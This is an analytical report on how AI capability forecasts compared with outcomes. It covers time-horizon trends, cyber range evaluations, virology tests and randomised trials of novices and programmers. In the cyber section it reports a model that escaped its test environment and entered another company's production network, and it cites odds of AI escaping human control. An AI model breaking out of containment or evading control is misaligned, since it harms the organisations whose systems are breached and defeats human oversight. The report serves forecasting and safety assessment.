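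Other leaders' predictions have had mixed results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as failures Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In mathematics, leaders did better than the experts. Demis Hassabis had allowed a year and a half for a Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, and it took about 20 months, though the solution came from OpenAI. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with predicting the recent progress in mathematics in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

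Some predictions are too vague or too recent to judge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in April 2025 that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*.

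Todd's "only a little" is therefore right for Hassabis and just about right for Amodei if Amodei meant Anthropic, but it does not fit Musk, or Amodei if he meant the whole industry. The rule of thumb is also generous, since a forecast can be off by a factor of three and still qualify as good when the event takes longer than the leader said. A planner could use the rule to turn a leader's date into a range, but would still need to check whether the leader meant one company or the whole industry.

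### Lists of what AI will and won't do

Cotra took a more careful approach in January 2026. Alongside her numerical forecasts, she published in Planned Obsolescence five tasks that AI could not yet do but probably would by the end of the year, and five that it probably still would not. She was about 80% confident in each, so she expected about one error in each list. Each list covers the same five fields at different levels of difficulty:

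| Field | AI probably will | AI probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match top players at a complex new game |
| Organising | Run a child's party for about 20 guests | Run a wedding for 100 guests |
| Film | Make a coherent 4-minute video | Make a 10-minute film fit for a festival |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure |
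| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Write a paper that a top journal would publish |

Her forecast for the last of these was too slow. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, and such results comfortably meet the standard of top journals. She expected one error in five, so this one does not show that her list was biased. The deadline for the other tasks is 31 December, and she planned to rely on friends who know the models well to judge those that are expensive to test.

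None of the ten tasks is dangerous, but Cotra also gave odds for several extreme events by the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, by which she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would escape human control so completely that even the US military could not stop them. If neither happens by the deadline, we will learn little about whether these odds were right.

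A list of things AI will do by a deadline, paired with a list of things it won't, as in Cotra's predictions, can reveal errors in both directions. A prediction that AI will do something by a deadline can turn out too fast but not too slow, because it counts as right however early the event happens. Only a prediction that AI won't do something by then can turn out too slow. Most published lists consist almost entirely of predictions that AI will do something.

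The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The predictions come without probabilities, so we cannot tell whether they were overconfident. A 48% success rate is much more impressive if most people thought the events were unlikely than if they thought them near certain.

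The authors say their misses were errors of timing more than direction. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Someone did, but after the deadline. Such misses were too fast, but a prediction that something will happen within a year can hardly miss by being too slow. The main exceptions are predictions of decline, such as the mistaken one that investment in humanoid robots would fade.

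Accuracy also varied by subject. With half credit for partial hits, the report's 59 predictions published up to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The AI 2027 authors also found technology easier to forecast than politics. Only three predictions concerned AI safety, and two of them were hits.

### Selection and self-grading

AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records the "loudest" claims about AI. By September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The four failures included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Because bold predictions about AI are usually for rapid progress, a sample chosen for boldness will make forecasters in general look too fast, even if the cautious majority was too slow.

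Choosing predictions after the event has the opposite effect, because it can make lucky forecasters look skilled. If 100 people each make a prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right. Schmidt's successful prediction about mathematics is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also counts the similar predictions that failed.

Graders also favour predictions that are easy to check. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four, including human-level AI, as still open or too early to judge. Investment had grown faster than he expected, while openly available models had stayed within months of the leading ones instead of falling behind. According to the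 scorecard, concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard underweights the strategic claims that may matter more.

Most of the people in this section graded their own predictions, which can make a forecast look better than it was. Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded in the same conversation that it did not hold for every team. Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report's predictions from 2025 had two hits and five partial hits out of ten, which is 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. Honest graders can also disagree. The AI Futures Project rated the prediction that AI would function more like an employee in 2025 "fairly accurate", while AI Forecast Ledger marked a similar prediction by Altman as a failure.

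Not all forecasters who grade themselves are lenient. The AI Futures Project counted its revised view of early uplift against itself, and Todd and Cotra both concluded that their own forecasts had been too slow. That conclusion suits writers who warn that AI is advancing quickly and that society is unprepared, so it is not purely an admission against interest. Their benchmark and time-horizon forecasts are the most reliable part of this record, because someone else measured the outcomes. For claims that require judgment, the Aschenbrenner scorecard usefully lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. Its verdict on open models, for example, would be reopened if they fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

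## Trend lines for cyberattack skill and long software tasks

Some forecasters fit a curve to past test results and extend it. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, so these forecasts are easier to check than a scenario or a panel's median. But the forecaster still chooses which AI models to include and where the trend begins, and those choices can change the forecast a great deal.

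### Estimating a doubling time

The calculation begins with a single model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula for the probability p that a model completes a task that takes a human expert t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the left side falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes. For example, a hypothetical model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

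The forecaster then fits a straight line through the logarithms of record-setting models' horizons, as the organisers of AI Digest's 2026 survey do. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. Suppose that four record-setting models, released four months apart, have horizons of 4, 8, 11 and 32 minutes. The line rises by 0.236 doublings a month, which is one doubling every 4.2 months. Six months after the last model, it reaches 74 minutes. Without the last model, the doubling time becomes 5.5 months and the forecast for the same date falls to 41 minutes.

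A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Growth might eventually level off in an S-curve, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data cannot show where growth would level off until it starts to slow.

### The UK institute's cyber series

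The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has applied this approach to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It focuses on the 80% horizon. It also caps how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

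In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The revision raised expected yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both trend lines.

Projecting forward from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon shows roughly how surprising the new models were. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows to 16 × 2^(m/D) minutes after m months. After six months, in late March 2026, it would have reached about 27 minutes at the November rate or 39 minutes at the February rate. The new models appeared just after that. AISI's set has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every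 attempt.

If we take eight hours as the new horizon, growth from 16 minutes would have taken 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on either line and six tasks are too few to establish a horizon. But even a two-hour horizon would have meant three doublings in about half a year, or one every two months.

AISI says that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. But a planner who had treated either line as a forecast would have expected much slower progress than actually occurred.

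When AISI recalculated the February line leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the line was not obviously a bad fit. Over a year, those limits correspond to growth of 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold, a fairly narrow range. However, this test shows only how much the line depends on each past model. It does not show how far the next model will be from the line, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

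### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), measured the jump with an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and compared the new models with the linear trend since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview had a score that the trend would have reached around November, about seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

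The seven-month lead is smaller than the time horizons suggest, and it is probably the better estimate because it draws on benchmarks where the best models still had room to improve. It isn't independent of AISI's work, because the index includes AISI's hacking exercises and simulated company networks. Epoch AI lists the networks among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most.

The estimate also depends on which version of Mythos Preview we count. Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one, which it gave to selected partners in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and some people who saw no great leap were judging that version.

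Epoch AI applies its seven-month figure mainly to exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark for this that Epoch AI knew of. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

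The software library curl provides some evidence for that view. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. This was a demanding test because there may have been little left to find, so the result is better evidence of how good the older models were than of the new model's limits.

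### METR's software trend and the faster pace since 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible new doubling time at four months.

The paper gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. Ten months later, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of 4.9 hours, and the faster doubling time of four months gives 10.4 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The long-run trend was therefore too slow and the faster one was close, though the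 two measurements are not strictly comparable because METR had added tasks in the meantime.

AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview therefore barely changed the software trend, although it far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. The difference may be partly because METR measured the weaker, early version of the model.

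The choice between the two rates also helps explain the LEAP expert panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon in December 2026. The published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eight months of growth from there gives 3.3 hours with the older trend's seven-month doubling time, which is close to the panel's forecast, and 5.6 hours with a 4.2-month doubling time.

Two other sets of data point to a change of pace in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that progress on a general scale of AI capability became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the twofold increase the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast.

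The second set comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested AI models' hacking skill with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Over 18 months, the first rate implies 3.6-fold growth and the second 8.9-fold. Either start date is defensible. The recent period is the better guide if something lasting changed in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can shift its trend line more.

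### Errors in the horizons themselves

Each doubling in task length may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed data on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

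This casts some doubt on whether growth in horizons sped up in 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so later models crossed the easy stretch at around the time growth seemed to accelerate. The easy stretch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Rosetta Stone analysis found a similar change without using human task times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

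Mistakes in timing the human experts seem less serious. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because an error as large as the typical difference between two experts would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

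Such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given task length by about five months. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would also change the slope. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

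### A statistical forecast published in advance

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks that AI Digest's survey also covered. Because these forecasts were dated, they offer a cleaner test than the trend lines.

They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-curve from that rating to the benchmark score, which keeps forecasts from exceeding the maximum score. To choose a method, they fitted this one and five others to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. This method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. A method based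 on a statistical summary of other benchmark scores had a smaller error of 8.2 points, but the ratings were easier to obtain for leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast for models in a simple agent program and a high one for models in the best public setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple program and 62.2% in the best public setup. The outcomes in the table are Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

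| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best scores anyone reported, so the high forecasts are the right comparison. On SWE-bench Verified the high forecast was 6 points too high, within the method's usual error, and on Cybench it was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was far too slow, but Pimpale and colleagues had deliberately made it cautious because they had no public results from better-equipped agents. They had warned that their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer and might be too conservative, as it was on two of the three benchmarks.

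The formula and the survey respondents erred in the same directions and by similar amounts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Epoch AI attributed the respondents' Cybench error partly to their focus on how hard the exercises were. The formula does not involve such judgments, so this cannot be the only reason for slow forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues found that their simple program did almost as well on Cybench as the best public set-ups, and they suggested that few people had yet tried hard to raise the score. If developers then started trying, scores would rise faster than past trends implied.

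### When agreement between trend lines gives no warning

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation assumes that a trend will continue and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It suggests comparing several independent trend lines and trusting them more when they agree.

That advice would not have helped in early 2026. AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks was 4.7 months and METR's for software tasks was 4.2 months, but neither trend predicted the jump in April. Both were based mostly on the same companies' models over the same period, so a change in those models could make both forecasts wrong at once. Agreement between the trends is better evidence that each group measured past progress correctly than that the trend will continue.

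A forecaster can allow for breaks in a trend by looking at how often they have happened. AISI's revision in February and the jump in April both came within six months of its first estimate, and both were towards faster progress. A forecaster could reasonably have put a wide range around the 4.7-month line, with more room on the fast side, but two surprises are too few to determine how wide that range should be.

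### Was the April jump the start of a faster trend?

AISI said after the April results that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. A third possibility is a single step up followed by growth at the old rate. If the jump was isolated, later models would fall back towards the old trend line. After a single step, they would stay about as far above that line as Mythos Preview was, and with a faster trend, they would move further above it.

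Progress seemed to pause with the next model, Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Epoch AI found it only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On one benchmark of complete attacks, for example, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

Results from the autumn suggest the opposite. AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. Its 32-step range The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, and a newer version of the model did so in six of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while the company's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2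 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". This informal forecast had no date attached, but it was clearly too slow, and it came from people who had already seen the April jump. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, while its successor's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

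Success on Zero Energy makes it unlikely that April was an isolated peak. But it doesn't show whether growth is now faster than one doubling every 4.7 months, because estimating that requires success rates on tasks of many lengths, and a single network provides a success rate for only one length.

Evidence from outside cybersecurity somewhat supports a faster trend. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a general index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only one company.

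*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's software measurements in November with much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will automate research that requires judgment.

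Models that attackers can download trail the leading closed models in cyberattack skill. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the most capable of these at hacking in mid-2026, was 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had earlier been 6 to 10 months. Projecting only the closed models' trend will therefore give dates that are too early for attackers who rely on downloadable models, but assuming that the old gap will last may give dates that are too late.

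### Defended networks and real work

The networks in AISI's earlier ranges were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. Zero Energy is more realistic, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version.

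AISI nevertheless said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in mid-November, so the Metaculus forecaster who expected the first Critical rating in April 2027 was at least five months too slow.

The security company Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. It thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averages 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on avoiding detection, where Sol scored 51%. A trend line based on exploit tests alone would have missed how little evasion had improved.

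AI models have also broken into real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that escaped its test environment in July and got into another company's production network, an event now known as the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, though this incident did happen outside a simulation. The incident shows that such an attack is possible, but it can't be placed on a trend line without a count of failed attempts and a measure of how well the target was defended.

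*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations have been too fast for real software work. It compares projected 80% horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

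A constant gap of that size would delay the dates for real work without changing the doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that continues, the trend line could be too fast for the work the tests are meant to represent, even though it was too slow for the test results themselves. However, four months is a short period, and Naam's comparison uses horizons estimated from a general capability index instead of direct measurements on METR's tasks.

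## Written tests and randomised trials in biology and software

Test scores and practical results also differ in biology, where one forecast was too slow and another too fast. The median respondent to one survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. Respondents to a later survey expected 27% of novices with AI to complete three laboratory tasks, but only 5% did. Both forecasts concern the danger that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

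### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image, on how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, made it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety and two universities, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Its makers say it covers "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge", eWeek reports. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words.

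Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a format in which each question offers between four and ten statements and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so guessing rarely works. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask an AI or a colleague.

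In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model beat 94% of the virologists even within their own specialities.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder target in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, where 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute and SecureBio ran a separate study of how well virologists do on the test, to find out how AI already compared. They found that o3 matched the top team within months of the survey.

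Matching a team is slightly less than outperforming it, but that difference hardly makes up for a forecasting error of at least five years. The target was also hard to reach, because the best of five scores probably includes some luck.

The error is large even for a short lead time. A forecaster whose median is five years away, and who thinks the event has the same chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened yet, gives it about a 7% chance of happening in the first six months (1 − 0.5^(6/60)). One surprise of this size could be bad luck. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, but the same advance in AI could explain both.

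Much of the error may have come from respondents not knowing how good AI already was. SecureBio dates the first AI models that beat individual virologists to February 2024, before the survey, but the test's scores only became public in April 2025. Respondents who didn't know would have named a late date even if they judged the pace of progress correctly.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had such skills, and that the chance of an intentional release grows "by orders of magnitude" if AI gives them to hundreds of millions. This argument depends on users gaining the skills that the AI shows on the test.

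### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that assumption in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

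The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task and a well-equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goal. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups.

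Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble two pieces of DNA and get cells to produce a virus. Active Site used a harmless virus and unrelated materials for each task, so nobody made anything dangerous. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

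Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast how many participants would finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports these median forecasts. The last column is the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

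| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. That ranking is right for the success rates, but the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their main mistake was thinking that nearly a third of novices could do the work without AI, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it is to learn.

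The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. It held in more than 75% of the samples that Parry and colleagues drew at random from their data, but none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The superforecasters generally expected slower AI progress, which had made them less accurate on benchmarks in 2022 but helped them here. Their forecasts were also the closest for the internet-only group, where views about AI made no difference, so they probably had a better sense of how often beginners fail.

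### What nine finishers can show

Only nine people finished, too few to measure AI's effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

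The forecasters' expected ratio of 2.3 lies inside that interval, so it is consistent with the trial, but their forecast of a 27% success rate for the AI group is not. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI should have finished, rather than four. A standard 95% interval around four out of 77 runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The interval for the internet group runs from about 3% to 14% and includes the forecast of 12%. The forecasters could have been right about the internet group or about the relative benefit of AI, but not both.

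Results for the individual tasks are more favourable to AI. Besides the three core tasks, the trial tested accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
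| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The AI group's clearest gain was in growing cells, where it had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). Neither p-value is adjusted for the number of tasks tested. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, four tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

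Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so the estimate needs confirmation, but it is the best available of AI's effect on these novices' success. A benefit of that size is compatible with both the poor completion rate and OpenAI's cautious High rating for biological risk.

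Only 12 people in the AI group (16%) correctly assembled the DNA, the hardest of the three core tasks, so at most 16% could have finished all three. A forecast of 27% for all three is equivalent to about 65% for each task if success on one is unrelated to success on the others (0.65³ ≈ 0.27). Some forecasters may have found each task plausible without multiplying the chances together.

### Experienced programmers

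Forecasters had already made the same error about a trial in software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers for METR between February and June 2025. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects. For each task, the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI.

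The programmers forecast the effect of AI before they started, and 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts also forecast it. The last column gives each answer as a speed multiplier, the same scale as the uplift estimates for AI research. For example, a 24% cut in time means working about 1.3 times as fast (1 / 0.76).

| | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.3 |
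| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.6 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.6 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

AI slowed the programmers down. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been trivial or severe, but every forecast had predicted a speedup. Outside experts made worse forecasts than the programmers did, and experts in AI did no better than experts in economics.

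The programmers did not notice the slowdown, and after weeks of experience they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their error was specifically about AI. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own uplift from AI, including Anthropic's.

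Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable: programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The same tools might well have helped people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

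METR's next trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval −38% to +9%), and that 47 new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR's uplift estimates in the AI Futures Project's list come from these results.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some of their work for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take the programmer 20. The programmers also earned $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made them less willing to work without AI.

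*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to account for the missing work and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, so the figure is a rough guide to how much the missing work might matter rather than a best guess. The first trial had the same problem to some extent. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

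The programmers expected the tools of early 2025 to save them 24% of their time, and the ten who returned saved an estimated 18% with tools from less than a year later. If that estimate is close to the truth, their forecast was too fast by some months rather than simply wrong. A planner who assumed the original slowdown would last would soon have had a forecast that was too slow.

### Why high scores did not become laboratory skill

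The age of the models cannot explain why AI did so well on the virology test but helped novices so little in the laboratory. Participants in Active Site's trial could use o3, the model that matched the top team of virologists, and others of the same generation. The models' age does affect how long the trial's result will hold, especially for assembling DNA. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for that task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models made for biology make far fewer such errors.

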